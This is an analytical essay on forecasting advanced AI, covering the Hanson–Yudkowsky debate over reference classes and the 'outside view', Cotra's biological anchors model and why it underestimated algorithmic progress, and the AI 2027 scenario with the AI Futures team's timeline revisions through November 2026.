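Yudkowsky gave a fuller version of his standard in 2010, in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. He imagined a forecaster with records of a few hundred student assignments like those in the planning-fallacy experiments. A new student planned to finish the last three assignments 10, 9 and 10 days before the deadline, but finished them 1, 1 and 2 days before. The student now plans to finish 8 days early and starts to explain why this time will be different. The forecaster predicts that the student will finish one day early and offers to bet on it.

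Yudkowsky compared this to drawing balls from a barrel. The earlier balls are a good guide to the next one if there are many of them, the next one differs from them no more than they differ from one another, the forecaster picked them by the same rule, and the forces inside the barrel stay about the same. When all this is true, the forecaster can predict from the record and ignore arguments about the particular case. His main complaint was that people ignored such arguments about AI because they could ignore them when forecasting homework.

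Hanson's growth modes don't meet this standard. There are four of them, which gives three speed-ups. Suppose the next speed-up is drawn at random from the same distribution as those three. It is equally likely to have any rank in size among the four. The chance that it is the largest or the smallest, and therefore outside the range of the first three, is one half. With *n* past cases the chance is 2/(*n* + 1), which is about 1% for 200 assignments. The range of past speed-ups would therefore be an unreliable forecast even if the cases were perfectly similar. Hanson put the chance that the series would break at between a quarter and a half, which suggests that he knew this.

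The cases are not very similar either. Hanson measured the size of the largest brains for animals and economic output for people, so the first speed-up compares brain growth with economic growth. Only the other two speed-ups compare growth in the same quantity.

Hanson also chose his past cases because growth had sped up in them, whereas the homework forecaster chose assignments without regard to how late they were. AI belongs with Hanson's cases only if it speeds up growth too, which is part of what the forecaster wants to know. The cases can help estimate the size of a speed-up, but the forecaster needs other evidence that AI will cause one. Hanson used economic theory for that step.

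As for the forces at work, people's brains stayed much the same when they took up farming and then industry, while advanced AI would change what does the thinking. In this respect AI differs from farming and industry more than they differ from each other, and is closer to the arrival of humans, which is also in Hanson's series. So AI stays in the class despite the objection, but with only one close precedent.

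The growth data still has some value. Yudkowsky called the projection an interesting argument, but he didn't accept it because he thought the differences were too large. He was more annoyed that Hanson, in a June 2008 post, had told readers to expect "excuses" for treating AI as an exception. Hanson replied in the comments that he had spent far more time on Yudkowsky's arguments than most people had, and that it was unfair to say he was trying to end the discussion. Yudkowsky agreed that Hanson didn't usually do that, but said he had done it in this post.

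Another reader pointed out that someone can expect a kind of evidence to be weak and still consider it, which seems to be Hanson's position. He could reasonably expect little from detailed stories about AI, but the homework studies can't show how little, since they tested only stories about homework and similar tasks.

### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky wrote his 2010 post partly in reply to taw, a contributor to the forum Less Wrong. Taw had grouped belief in a coming singularity with other beliefs in a new world, "be it good or evil", and said that no such belief had ever come true. Hanson's class gave a very different forecast, and Yudkowsky could think of a third that suited his own views. He called this "reference class tennis", because each side can keep proposing a different class and nobody has a rule for choosing between them.

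| Class | Past members | Forecast for advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs in the coming of a new world | Failed prophecies, such as the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel | Nothing much happens |
| Growth modes | Animal brains, humans, farming, industry | The whole economy speeds up until it doubles in weeks |
| Changes in how optimization works | The first replicator, design by humans instead of by evolution | Far more change than past trends suggest, beginning, in Yudkowsky's view, with a single AI |

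Taw's class gives the most definite forecast but has the weakest basis. A record of no successes doesn't imply a chance of zero. By Laplace's rule, 200 failed prophecies would leave the next one with a chance of 1 in 202. Some of the prophecies were of the end of humanity, which would have left nobody to record a success. The larger problem is that the class groups forecasts by how they sound, regardless of what was supposed to make them come true. A prediction in 1750 that machines would multiply world output many times over would have belonged in the class, and it would have been right. The record is still a good reason to ask for strong evidence when someone predicts that the world will be transformed.

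The first member of Yudkowsky's own class is the first replicator, a molecule or set of molecules that copied itself. He had described it in one of the 2008 posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint. In his account, nothing in the universe built on earlier successes for about nine billion years after the Big Bang. A star that burned for an unusually long time didn't make later stars burn longer. How common a thing was depended on how easily it formed by accident and how long it lasted.

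Yudkowsky supposed, for illustration, that the first replicator had a 10⁻³⁰ chance of forming by accident and that it made ten billion copies of itself, which raised the chance of coming across the pattern to 10⁻²⁰. But the copying errors mattered much more than the number of copies. Some faulty copies were better at copying themselves, so they became more common, and further errors produced better ones still. Any mountain probably weighed far more than all the early replicators together, yet everything alive descends from them. No earlier trend would have predicted this, so a forecaster would have needed to work out what happens when something copies itself with occasional errors.

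Hanson accepted this history, except that he thought life had probably begun before the Earth existed. The example shows that a forecast from past cases can fail completely, but not that reasoning about causes would have done better. Yudkowsky doubted that his own reasoning would have, and admitted that he might have expected the molecule to reach the walls of its tidal pool and stop.

The first replicator also had no rivals to copy its improvements and nobody to trade with, because nothing else in the universe was searching for better designs. This is an important difference from an advanced AI, which would appear among people, companies and other AIs that could do both. Yudkowsky used the comparison only to suggest how large an event self-improving AI might be, and he said that nobody could extrapolate from it. With only two members, his class would be an even poorer guide than Hanson's.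 By the same calculation as before, a third member drawn from the same distribution would fall outside the range of the first two about two times in three.

Yudkowsky's deeper complaint was that forecasters can only settle which past case is the right comparison after the outcome is known. If one AI improves itself far beyond everyone else, people will say AI was like the origin of life. If the whole economy speeds up, they will say it was like farming, and if nothing happens, they will say it was like the prophecies of Daniel. He preferred to avoid this argument and make vague predictions by reasoning about causes.

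The same problem arose when the two men discussed whether it is safe to broadcast messages to aliens. Hanson thought that earlier contacts between peoples were the obvious reference class. Someone, evidently Yudkowsky, asked why he didn't extrapolate the trend of contacts becoming more peaceful as technology advanced, which would predict extremely peaceful aliens. Yudkowsky suspected that people in this position start with a conclusion, look for a class that supports it, and then use the words "outside view" to hide how they chose.

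Choosing a narrower class doesn't necessarily help. *You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class*, a Less Wrong post from August 2025, gives an example from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. A forecaster who compares a future war with all past wars may miss what is special about nuclear weapons, but one who looks only at wars between nuclear powers has hardly any cases. A commenter on *contrarianism and reference class forecasting* recommended using only the cases that belong to every proposed class. This works well for car insurance, where a company can look up young drivers who own fast cars. For AI, the growth modes and the changes in optimization have about one case in common, the arrival of human beings. Nobody prophesied that arrival, so adding the class of prophesied events leaves no cases.

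### The exchange over abstractions

Hanson disliked Yudkowsky's contrast between surface analogies and deep causes. On 19 November 2008 he proposed talking instead about abstractions, meaning descriptions that keep some details of a thing and drop the rest. For example, a hammer's length and the mass of its head matter for how hard it hits, its volume and mass matter for carrying it in a tool kit, and its texture and color matter for displaying it on a wall. If a hammer resembles a mask in texture and color, that helps predict how it would look as decoration, but not how hard it would be to carry. Hanson concluded that no feature is deep or shallow in itself, and that the right abstraction depends on the purpose.

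Hanson thought the suitable concepts for comparing the creation of machine minds with past events came from research on innovation and economic growth. In those terms, the arrivals of humans, farming and industry were similar to the arrival of AI in the ways that mattered. He later described Yudkowsky's scenario as a sudden speed-up in growth, caused by a new kind of feedback, in a largely independent system whose capacity depends mainly on its knowledge. Economists had studied systems of that general kind for decades.

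Yudkowsky (2008) replied the next day, in *Whence Your Abstractions?*, that an abstraction is a decision to group things together for the purpose of prediction. He argued that using one word, "singularity", for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI comes close to assuming the conclusion. In the tool kit example, Hanson had listed volume and mass, but shape matters too, because a thin pin ten feet long has very little volume and is very awkward to carry. People notice this when they imagine putting the pin into the kit. They choose the relevant features by thinking about what will happen, so the choice of a class depends on a rough causal story, even if the forecaster then uses only statistics.

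This is a strong argument against treating any class as neutral, but it doesn't favor Yudkowsky's class over Hanson's. Both depend on a causal story, and Hanson's could be the better one. Yudkowsky also noticed that Hanson's examples all examined the hammer itself. None drew a conclusion about the hammer from other objects, but Hanson was drawing conclusions about AI from farming.

Hanson defended his concepts by appealing to his rule that concepts should first prove useful on familiar subjects. Thousands of researchers had tested his concepts on such subjects. He gave the same advice to companies that asked whether prediction markets could forecast distant events. He said they could, but that anyone who doubted the markets should test them on questions with many forecasts and quick answers.

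Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have foreseen human intelligence using only concepts that had been tested before it existed. Hanson replied that it was hard to say what evidence such observers would have had, and conceded that some of them "may well not have had enough to do a decent job". His rule is a sensible guide to which concepts to trust, but there may be no trustworthy concept that covers a given case.

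Yudkowsky also questioned how much the economists' tests had established. He looked at an influential theory in which people produce new ideas by combining old ones. If each new idea combines three of the *N* ideas that already exist, the number of possible combinations is

N! / (3!(N − 3)!).

With 100 ideas there are 161,700 combinations of three, and with 1,000 there are about 166 million. People soon have far more combinations than they can explore, so progress depends on how many explorers there are. Yudkowsky pointed out that the theory uses only this last conclusion. Any other account in which ideas outnumber explorers would fit the historical data equally well, so the data don't support combinations of three in particular. He thought the same was true of Moore's law. Its record is consistent with progress that depends on the passage of time, on rising investment with diminishing returns,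 or on the work of researchers who think at a certain speed. These three accounts lead to different forecasts once machines do the research.

Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky thought the whole field was useless as a source of concepts. Yudkowsky said no, and that he wouldn't be surprised if the theory were fine for economists' purposes. He then asked what would have happened to Moore's law if computers had been able to run human-level researchers in 1970, and which well-tested concepts Hanson would use to answer. Hanson cited a paper of his that applied a standard growth model to machine workers, calling it "an early and crude attempt". Yudkowsky found that workers in the model became cheaper but never thought faster. He asked how many new assumptions one can add to a model before it no longer counts as tested.

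That question is difficult for Hanson because economists had tested their models only on economies in which people did the research, so any model of machine researchers had to add something untested. Near the end of the exchange, Hanson accepted that a model could reasonably treat the speed of researchers separately from their number, which is the sort of addition Yudkowsky wanted.

Hanson still gives the same advice. In *Vet Abstractions*, a later blog post, he calls the use of untested abstractions his main criticism of discussions of AI risk. He suggests trying an abstract claim on known examples and checking whether related abstractions lead to the same answer. A reader replied that respected scholars had overseen medicine for centuries while getting most of it wrong, and that evidence anyone could check, such as experiments, finally helped. This is a useful correction to the argument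 from thousands of researchers, because their number matters less than whether the data could have proved them wrong.

Hanson agreed in 2010 that the inside and outside views are ends of a continuum. If so, nobody can win the argument just by calling their own view the outside one. Yudkowsky asked how the argument should proceed once someone claims that their reference class is better because their abstractions are nearer the surface. He suggested listing the events behind each claim without the labels. Hanson's evidence would then be four doubling times, for animal brains, hunters, farmers and the modern economy, and the step from these to self-improving AI looked weak to Yudkowsky. Hanson preferred to compare the abstractions themselves and their records. Forecasters can do both, and either would be more productive than proposing another reference class.

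### Kokotajlo's proposal to drop the term

By 2021 the term "outside view" had become confusing. Someone told Daniel Kokotajlo that people had to use the outside view to understand an AGI takeoff, a rapid rise in an AGI's abilities, because nobody had ever seen one. He thought this was backwards, since a record of past takeoffs is what would make the outside view work. In *Taboo "Outside View"* he listed the different things he had heard people call the outside view.

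| Practice | What the forecaster does |
|---|---|
| Reference class forecasting | Looks up how often an outcome followed in similar situations |
| Trend extrapolation | Continues a curve, such as the growth of world output |
| Combining methods | Averages several answers, with weights chosen by intuition |
| Bias correction | Moves a date later because people interested in AI may expect it too soon |
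| Deference to the many | Adopts the view of surveys, markets or conventional wisdom |
| Distrust of weirdness | Lowers a probability because the idea resembles science fiction |
| Priors | Starts from a low probability, sometimes on intuition alone |
| Ajeya Cotra's model of AI timelines | Estimates when enough computing power to train transformative AI will be affordable |

Kokotajlo made a similar list for "inside view", and Cotra's model was on both lists. The inside-view list also included trend extrapolation, if the forecaster gave a reason for choosing the trend. He guessed that only about a fifth of the uses of "outside view" he heard involved reference classes, although the psychologists' results were only about reference classes. The experiments suggested using past cases to correct for optimism, but people were now using "outside view" for corrections they chose by feel, often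 without considering biases in the other direction.

He wanted forecasters to stop saying "outside view" and name the practice they were using, though he did not object to any of the practices. His list of replacements includes "analogy", for a comparison with fewer cases or looser similarities than a reference class requires. By that definition, taw, Hanson and Yudkowsky had mostly been exchanging analogies. A forecaster can still learn from an analogy, but can't claim that experiments have shown analogies to work better than detailed reasoning.

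Two later reviews of the post defended the old terms. The first reviewer had often found the outside view valuable to remember, and argued that people also misuse words such as "truth" and "capitalism" without anyone giving them up. The reviewer objected to a permanent ban because to "taboo" a word on Less Wrong means to do without it for a while to see what one meant by it. They also said that the slogan had tended to make conversations worse, and would have preferred Kokotajlo to recommend asking people what they mean. Kokotajlo called this milder version very sensible but stood by his own. He said other people had told him that the slogan helped, and suggested that a poll might settle it.

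The second reviewer agreed that calling Hanson's growth series an outside view had made the reasoning sound stronger than it was. They kept both terms, using "outside" for reasoning from patterns and "inside" for reasoning from mechanisms, without implying that science favors either. This seems the best solution because it removes the scientific credit that people attached to one side, which was Kokotajlo's concern, and keeps the distinction between patterns and mechanisms. That distinction is real, and Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about it.

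### Leaving one's own reference class

*You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class* applies Yudkowsky's argument to individual careers. People estimate what they can achieve from the records of others who worked without AI, and the post argues that these records are becoming obsolete. Someone designing a programming language alone used to need months to add a feature. With AI to write the code and documentation, that person now works more like a designer with a team of engineers. The worst outcome is still complete failure, but the best is much better than before. The post concludes that readers should be more ambitious and should hurry, before AI can do the work without them.

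This sounds like the student explaining why the next essay will be different, but the post's argument is stronger because it names a cause that has changed for everyone, which is Yudkowsky's condition for setting aside a base rate. The change affects only part of the record, though. The post says that the chance of total failure remains similar, so the old failure rates should still apply to a new company. The records of how long the work takes and how much a success achieves are more likely to be out of date.

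How far out of date the old record is depends on how much AI speeds up the work. A mathematician commented that AI tools made their own work at most 1.25 times as fast, and doubted the fivefold gain that the post seemed to suggest. A project that used to take ten months would take two with a fivefold gain, but eight if work were 1.25 times as fast, in which case the old record would still be a good guide. The comment is one person's estimate of the tools of mid-2025, which have improved a great deal since, so it can't settle the question now.

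### What could be tested

AI resembles both farming and the first replicator in some ways, so no experiment can show which one it is really like. But researchers can test how well people forecast with different kinds of reference classes. A commenter on *contrarianism and reference class forecasting* suggested a similar test, which would statistically compare rival rules of thumb on past cases.

Hanson's 2005 proposal is one place to start. Researchers could answer much of Yudkowsky's objection by collecting every prediction of an unprecedented event from a fixed set of old magazines and books, and writing the rules for what counts before looking at any outcomes. The success rate would still depend on those rules, but other people could change them and see how much the rate changed. If it stayed low under most reasonable rules, taw's suspicion of new worlds would have a proper basis. Looking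 at causes would gain support if forecasts with a detailed technical mechanism came true much more often than the rest.

A second test would measure how quickly reference classes become less useful for forecasting as the cases become less alike. Researchers could collect old forecasting questions and ask people who don't know the answers to rate how similar each question is to the past cases a forecaster might use. They could then compare the errors of forecasts from those cases with the errors of forecasts from causal arguments written at the time. Hanson's remark about crude outside views implies that the past cases should keep their advantage even when the similarity is poor, while Yudkowsky's barrel analogy implies that the advantage should shrink and eventually disappear. The growth modes are probably less similar to AI than any of the past cases in the sample would be to their questions,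 so applying the result to them would still require some extrapolation.

The claim about individual projects would be the easiest to check. Many companies and research groups have records of how long their projects took before they had AI, and could compare these with the times for similar projects now. They would need to include abandoned projects, because counting only finished ones would make AI look more helpful than it is.

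## Whether causal models can give dates for advanced AI

The weak inside view predicts only the direction of change, but planners also need a rough date. Several forecasters have therefore built causal models to estimate the year advanced AI might arrive.

Most of these models share a simple core. They estimate how much of some resource advanced AI will need, how much is available now and how fast the supply is growing. If AI needs *R* units, *C* units are available and the supply multiplies by *g* every year, the wait in years is

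t = log(R/C) / log(g).

Because of the logarithms, an error in the growth rate can do much more harm than an error in the requirement. Suppose the supply grows tenfold a year. Overestimating the requirement by a factor of ten delays the forecast by only one year. But a forecaster who thinks the supply triples each year will expect a wait about twice as long as the real one, even if they know the requirement exactly.

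### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, produced the best-known model of this kind in 2020. She asked when someone could afford enough computation, measured in arithmetic operations, to train transformative AI.

She started with the human brain, for which a common estimate is around 10¹⁵ operations a second. As Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay on Scott Alexander's blog, explains, she then estimated how much computation it would take to train a neural network that does as much, using the methods of the time. Nobody knew the answer, so she used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors:

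- All the operations a brain performs while a person grows up. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, which gives 10²⁴ operations, only about ten times what GPT-3 had needed. Cotra gave this anchor little weight because machines learned far less efficiently than children.
- A network the size of the brain, trained as engineers train present networks. The cost depends on how long the system must act before it learns whether it did well, so she worked out versions for seconds, weeks and years.
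- The information in the human genome, as a guide to how much the training has to discover.
- All the operations in the brains of all the animals that ever lived. Nematodes, which are tiny worms, are so numerous that the calculation ignored every other animal.

A weighted average of the anchors put the requirement about a trillion times above GPT-3. Cotra then estimated how fast cheaper chips, increased spending by companies, and better algorithms would close the gap. Forecasters combine these three trends into "effective compute", the amount of computation available adjusted for how efficiently researchers can use it.

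The model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In 2022 Cotra moved her own median to 2040. A year later, Tom Davidson published a version that accounted for AI speeding up AI research, which moved the model's median from 2053 to 2043.

### "The Trick That Never Works"

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejected the whole approach. The essay, mostly an imaginary dialogue, opens in 1988 with the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose book *Mind Children* used a comparison with the brain to project human-level AI for about 2010. Yudkowsky presented Cotra's report as a more elaborate version of the same flawed method.

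Yudkowsky's main argument was that AI and brains use resources differently, so one can't infer how much an AI needs from how much a brain uses. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AI should have arrived once engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. He thought that predicting AI's arrival by when computers would match the brain's operations was no better founded.

The comparison with watts is a little unfair. Supplying a computer with more electricity had never made it more intelligent, whereas by 2020 there was good evidence that training networks with more computation made them more capable. That evidence gave Cotra a reason to count operations, but it didn't show how much computation human-level ability would take, so she needed the anchors to estimate that.

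Yudkowsky also objected to her treatment of algorithms. She assumed that better methods would halve the computation needed for a task every two or three years, which comes to about a fiftyfold gain over the 15 years before his essay. This implied that researchers could have matched the achievements of 2021 using the methods of 2006 and fifty times the computing power, which he found absurd. He thought progress came from new approaches that could do what the old ones couldn't do with any reasonable amount of computing power. Such an approach could arrive before the 2050s and make her calculation irrelevant.

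He would also have objected to a dated forecast that didn't rely on biology. Such a forecast still requires an estimate of how much of something AI needs, and he thought people learn this only when they are close to building it. He considered "AGI eventually" a rare safe prediction about something new, because human brains prove that the problem has a solution and people keep working on it. But he thought forecasters almost never got the date of an invention right until it was about two years away, and often not even then. Some people had foreseen nuclear weapons, for example, but not that they would arrive in 1945.

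By the end of the dialogue, he had concluded that the method revealed very little about when AGI would arrive. Separately, his own view of AI led him to think that Cotra's dates were too late, but he did not offer a date in their place.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, replied that the model was more useful for putting rough limits on the date than for picking one. Yudkowsky's dialogue had already considered a version of this defense, that the estimate is a soft upper limit because new methods can only reduce the computation AI needs. He answered that people who don't know how to build a mind may also waste far more computation than a brain uses, so the estimate could fail as an upper limit too.

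### What went wrong with the forecast

By early 2026, a median in the 2050s looked much too late to most people who followed AI. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten that February, used a 2025 report card in which John Crox compared the inputs of Cotra's and Davidson's models with measurements by the research group Epoch AI.

The models' estimates of spending and chip prices were close, so in 2020 Cotra had more or less foreseen the enormous data centers of the following years. The models left out a third factor, the increasing length of training runs. Their serious mistake was to underestimate progress in algorithms. They assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but efficiency rose by about 200% a year, or threefold. Overall, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the predicted 3.6-fold.

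The formula at the start of this section shows how much this matters for a gap of twelve orders of magnitude. The first row uses the models' inputs, and the other rows use corrected ones.

| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | Growth of effective compute | Years to close the gap | Date, counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold a year, as the models assumed | 3.6-fold | 22 | 2042 |
| 3-fold, with the models' hardware growth | 8.3-fold | 13 | 2033 |
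| 3-fold, with the measured hardware growth | 10.7-fold | 12 | 2032 |

This is cruder than the real models, in which spending growth later slows, but it gives nearly the same answers. When Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's model, it gave 2030 as the date for AGI. Most of the correction comes from one input. The anchors drew most of the ridicule, but Alexander found that removing all of them except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changed the result.

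Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. Her estimate of how fast they improve came mainly from a single paper, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition program had halved every 16 months. She assumed a longer halving time because researchers can work directly on a narrow test but could not yet work directly on transformative AI. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where people have already found most of the savings.

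The paper's figure would have been too slow even without her adjustment. A halving every 16 months is a gain of about 1.7 times a year, which gives a date of 2038 in the simple calculation. A careful forecaster in 2020 could hardly have found the right number, but could have admitted how little was known about it. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, later complained that the model's results were overconfident because it treated algorithmic efficiency as a single fixed value. A pseudonymous blogger, Nostalgebraist, had already noticed that the model, for all its complexity, depended on one or two guesses. He thought the important one was Moore's law, and mentioned algorithms almost as an aside.

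Alexander concluded that one bad parameter had spoiled an otherwise sound approach. A critic on Less Wrong replied that the method itself was flawed. The critic argued that averaging guesses works only if the process that produced them is connected to reality, and that the number of operations in ancient worms plainly has no bearing on how to build AI. The highest and lowest anchors had canceled out, but the critic said that two absurd estimates on opposite sides of a sensible one don't make it more trustworthy, and that they suggest its author couldn't tell sensible estimates from absurd ones.

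David Schneider-Joseph found a better example of the same fault, and Alexander repeated the example in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated that AI methods were about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. But most of her comparisons would have given a similar answer 20 years earlier or later. She assumed that algorithms improve by 30% a year, which is about 190-fold over 20 years. An estimate that would be similar despite a change of that size contains little information about the state of AI in 2020.

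The two sides also disagree about whether Yudkowsky's new approach ever arrived. Alexander thinks it didn't, since ability has mostly continued to follow effective compute. The critic pointed to having models reason at length before answering, a technique that spread from 2024. By one estimate, GPT-5 took only about two and a half times as much computation to train as GPT-4, while each earlier numbered version had taken about a hundred times as much as the last. Alexander regards this as a small change in a trend that Cotra wasn't measuring. Other readers of the critic's post agreed with Alexander that it didn't overturn Cotra's framework.

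Yudkowsky's directional claim needed less than this. He had argued that AI would come before the 2050s, either because existing methods would succeed quickly or because a long wait would leave time for someone to invent better ones. Either would bring an earlier date, so he didn't have to know which would happen. This is close to the best use of the weak inside view. He gave little reason for dismissing a third possibility, that existing methods would stall and nobody would find a replacement, though this hasn't happened so far.

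In a comment published by Astral Codex Ten, a reader of Alexander's reassessment suggested a less technical explanation, that social pressure may have more or less fixed the answer in advance. On this view, if Cotra had used the right figure for algorithms, she might have adjusted something else to keep the result respectable. The reader noted that she later revised her dates in the same direction as general opinion, and that she attributed this mainly to further thought and conversation, not to events. Alexander replied that the study she relied on was practically the only usable one at the time, so she had little choice. The arithmetic supports him on this input, but the reader was right that the model had others. Outsiders cannot settle the question, which is a disadvantage of any model with many adjustable parts.

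### Errors in multiplied estimates

Defenders of models like Cotra's often compare them to Fermi estimates, which multiply several guessed quantities. Fermi estimates work better than most people expect. Suppose an estimate has five inputs and each is off by a factor of two, up or down at random. On a logarithmic scale, each error is a step of log₁₀2, or 0.30. Independent steps partly cancel, so the typical total error is 0.30 × √5 = 0.67. Since 10^0.67 is about 4.7, the estimate is usually within a factor of five or so of the true value.

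The Less Wrong critic used it to estimate the number of car dealerships in the United States, guessing how often people buy cars, how long a sale takes and how many salespeople a dealership has. The estimate was about 6,000, a tenth of the 60,000 that the critic gave as the true figure. The error was larger than usual, but the result was still decent for someone who had never bought a car.

The method fails when the errors aren't independent or when one is very large. If all five inputs are too high by a factor of two, the answer is too high by a factor of 32. If four are off by a factor of two and the fifth by a factor of a thousand, the typical error is a factor of about 1,100, so careful work on the other four adds almost nothing. Averaging over several anchors doesn't help if they all share the bad input, as Cotra's anchors shared her estimate of algorithmic progress.

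Errors in growth rates are especially serious because they compound every year. Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress was too low by a factor of 2.3 a year, which seems ordinary for a Fermi estimate. After five years the error had grown to a factor of about 65, and after ten it would be about 4,300. A forecaster checking each input for plausibility could easily accept this one and look harder at the anchors, where an error of the same size matters far less.

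### AI 2027

Kokotajlo shared Cotra's interest in effective compute but replaced the biological estimates with his own, and his dates were much earlier. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how AI might automate coding by early 2027 and then improve itself to superintelligence, a level far beyond human ability, by the end of that year.

The 2027 in the title was the team's single most likely year for AGI, though many readers took it as the forecast. AGI could arrive decades later than that year but not decades earlier, so the median falls after it. Kokotajlo's median slipped from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing, and his colleagues' medians ranged from the late 2020s to the early 2030s. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested reading the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed.

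In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a member of the team, defended the scenario's level of detail. He said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through specific hypotheses is valuable even when each one is unlikely. This is a fair defense of a scenario as an exercise, but Hanson's warning about accumulating error still applies to anyone who treats the whole story as probable.

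The team supported its dates with a model that continued the growth in the length of coding task that AI could complete. In June 2025 a blogger who writes as titotal published a long criticism of it. The main target was a version of the curve in which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months, all the doublings together take

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T.

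With a first doubling of five months, the curve reaches tasks of infinite length in 50 months. The result is the same whether AI can now manage tasks of a second or a day, because the calculation doesn't include the starting length. Choosing this curve therefore nearly guaranteed an answer within a few years, and measurements of what AI could already do had very little effect on it. Titotal thought the team had neither the theory nor the data to justify such a strong assumption.

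Lifland agreed with some of the criticisms and promised several changes to the write-up, but still disagreed about method. There are some reasons to assume that each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. A person who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year project without learning much more. An AI that could handle work of any length would also have an infinite horizon by definition, so the curve must bend upward at some point if such an AI is possible. These arguments support an eventual bend, but they don't show that each doubling is 10% shorter or that the bend has started, and the forecast date depended on both.

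### The AI Futures Model

The team released a replacement, the AI Futures Model, on 31 December 2025. It has three stages. In the first, effective compute grows until AI automates coding. In the second, AI also acquires "research taste", the skill of choosing and designing good experiments. The third is an intelligence explosion, whose speed depends on how much each improvement helps to produce the next. Human researchers, AI labor and computing power contribute to progress in every stage, so the model can represent AI speeding up its own development.

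The new model's first milestone is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for code. The model puts this milestone about three to five years later than the old one did. The date moved because the team improved the model, not because AI progress slowed, which shows how much the earlier date depended on how the team had set up the calculation.

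The next revision instead moved the forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. New measurements suggested that the length of task AI could complete was doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. If ten doublings remained, that change alone would bring the date forward by 15 months.

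Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of how long a task an AI must reliably complete to count as an automated coder, from three years of human work to one. He said he did so because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, was impressive. Cutting the requirement to a third removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months, from the forecast. So a sizable part of the revision came from his new estimate of the required task length, which cannot be measured in advance.

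In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in August that task length had "huge weaknesses" as a guide. They weren't sure that any finite length corresponds to an automated coder. They added two other guides: the revenue of the leading AI company, and "uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. They liked uplift best, and a simple version of the calculation uses only three numbers.

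An uplift of 1 means AI has no effect on engineers' speed, so the model tracks the excess over 1. Kokotajlo estimated that engineers worked twice as fast with AI, that the excess doubled every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings (log₂19), or about 21 months. The table varies one of these numbers at a time.

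| Present uplift | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Months from August 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 | September 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The team discussed all the alternative figures. The uplift of 4 came from a survey of Anthropic's staff, who may well have exaggerated. The uplift of 1.2 was the top of the range in a study by the evaluation group METR, which thought its own numbers were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Ordinary disagreement about how useful AI already is therefore moves the forecast date by about a year and a half. That is a large range for a planner, but far smaller than the decades that separated forecasters in 2020.

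All three guides gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for confidence. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and the AI Futures Project conceded that they might have been unconsciously biased toward their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, although Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before he set his numbers. So this agreement is weak evidence that the methods are right.

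Kokotajlo's fourth check was to compare the scenario's own predictions with events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found progress running at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure later raised to 75%. A writer on the blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mainly from benchmark scores and data centers, while uplift, which matters most for self-improvement, stood at only 17% of the prediction. A reply, evidently from the scenario's authors, pointed out that the leading companies' revenue had since exceeded the forecast. The uplift figure is also low partly because the team had revised its estimate of where uplift stood at the start. Even so, the average pace conceals large differences between its components.

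### The revision of November 2026

Three months after the August update, the forecast dates moved again. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast), and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from these figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

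All the authors now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless AI development was deliberately slowed. By this they mean that a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all mental work before 2028.

| Update | Median forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion in 2028 (Kokotajlo); superhuman coder, a slightly harder milestone than the automated coder, in 2030 (Lifland) |
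| December 2025 | Automated coder in late 2029 (Kokotajlo) or early 2032 (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) or mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher around the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 (all authors) |

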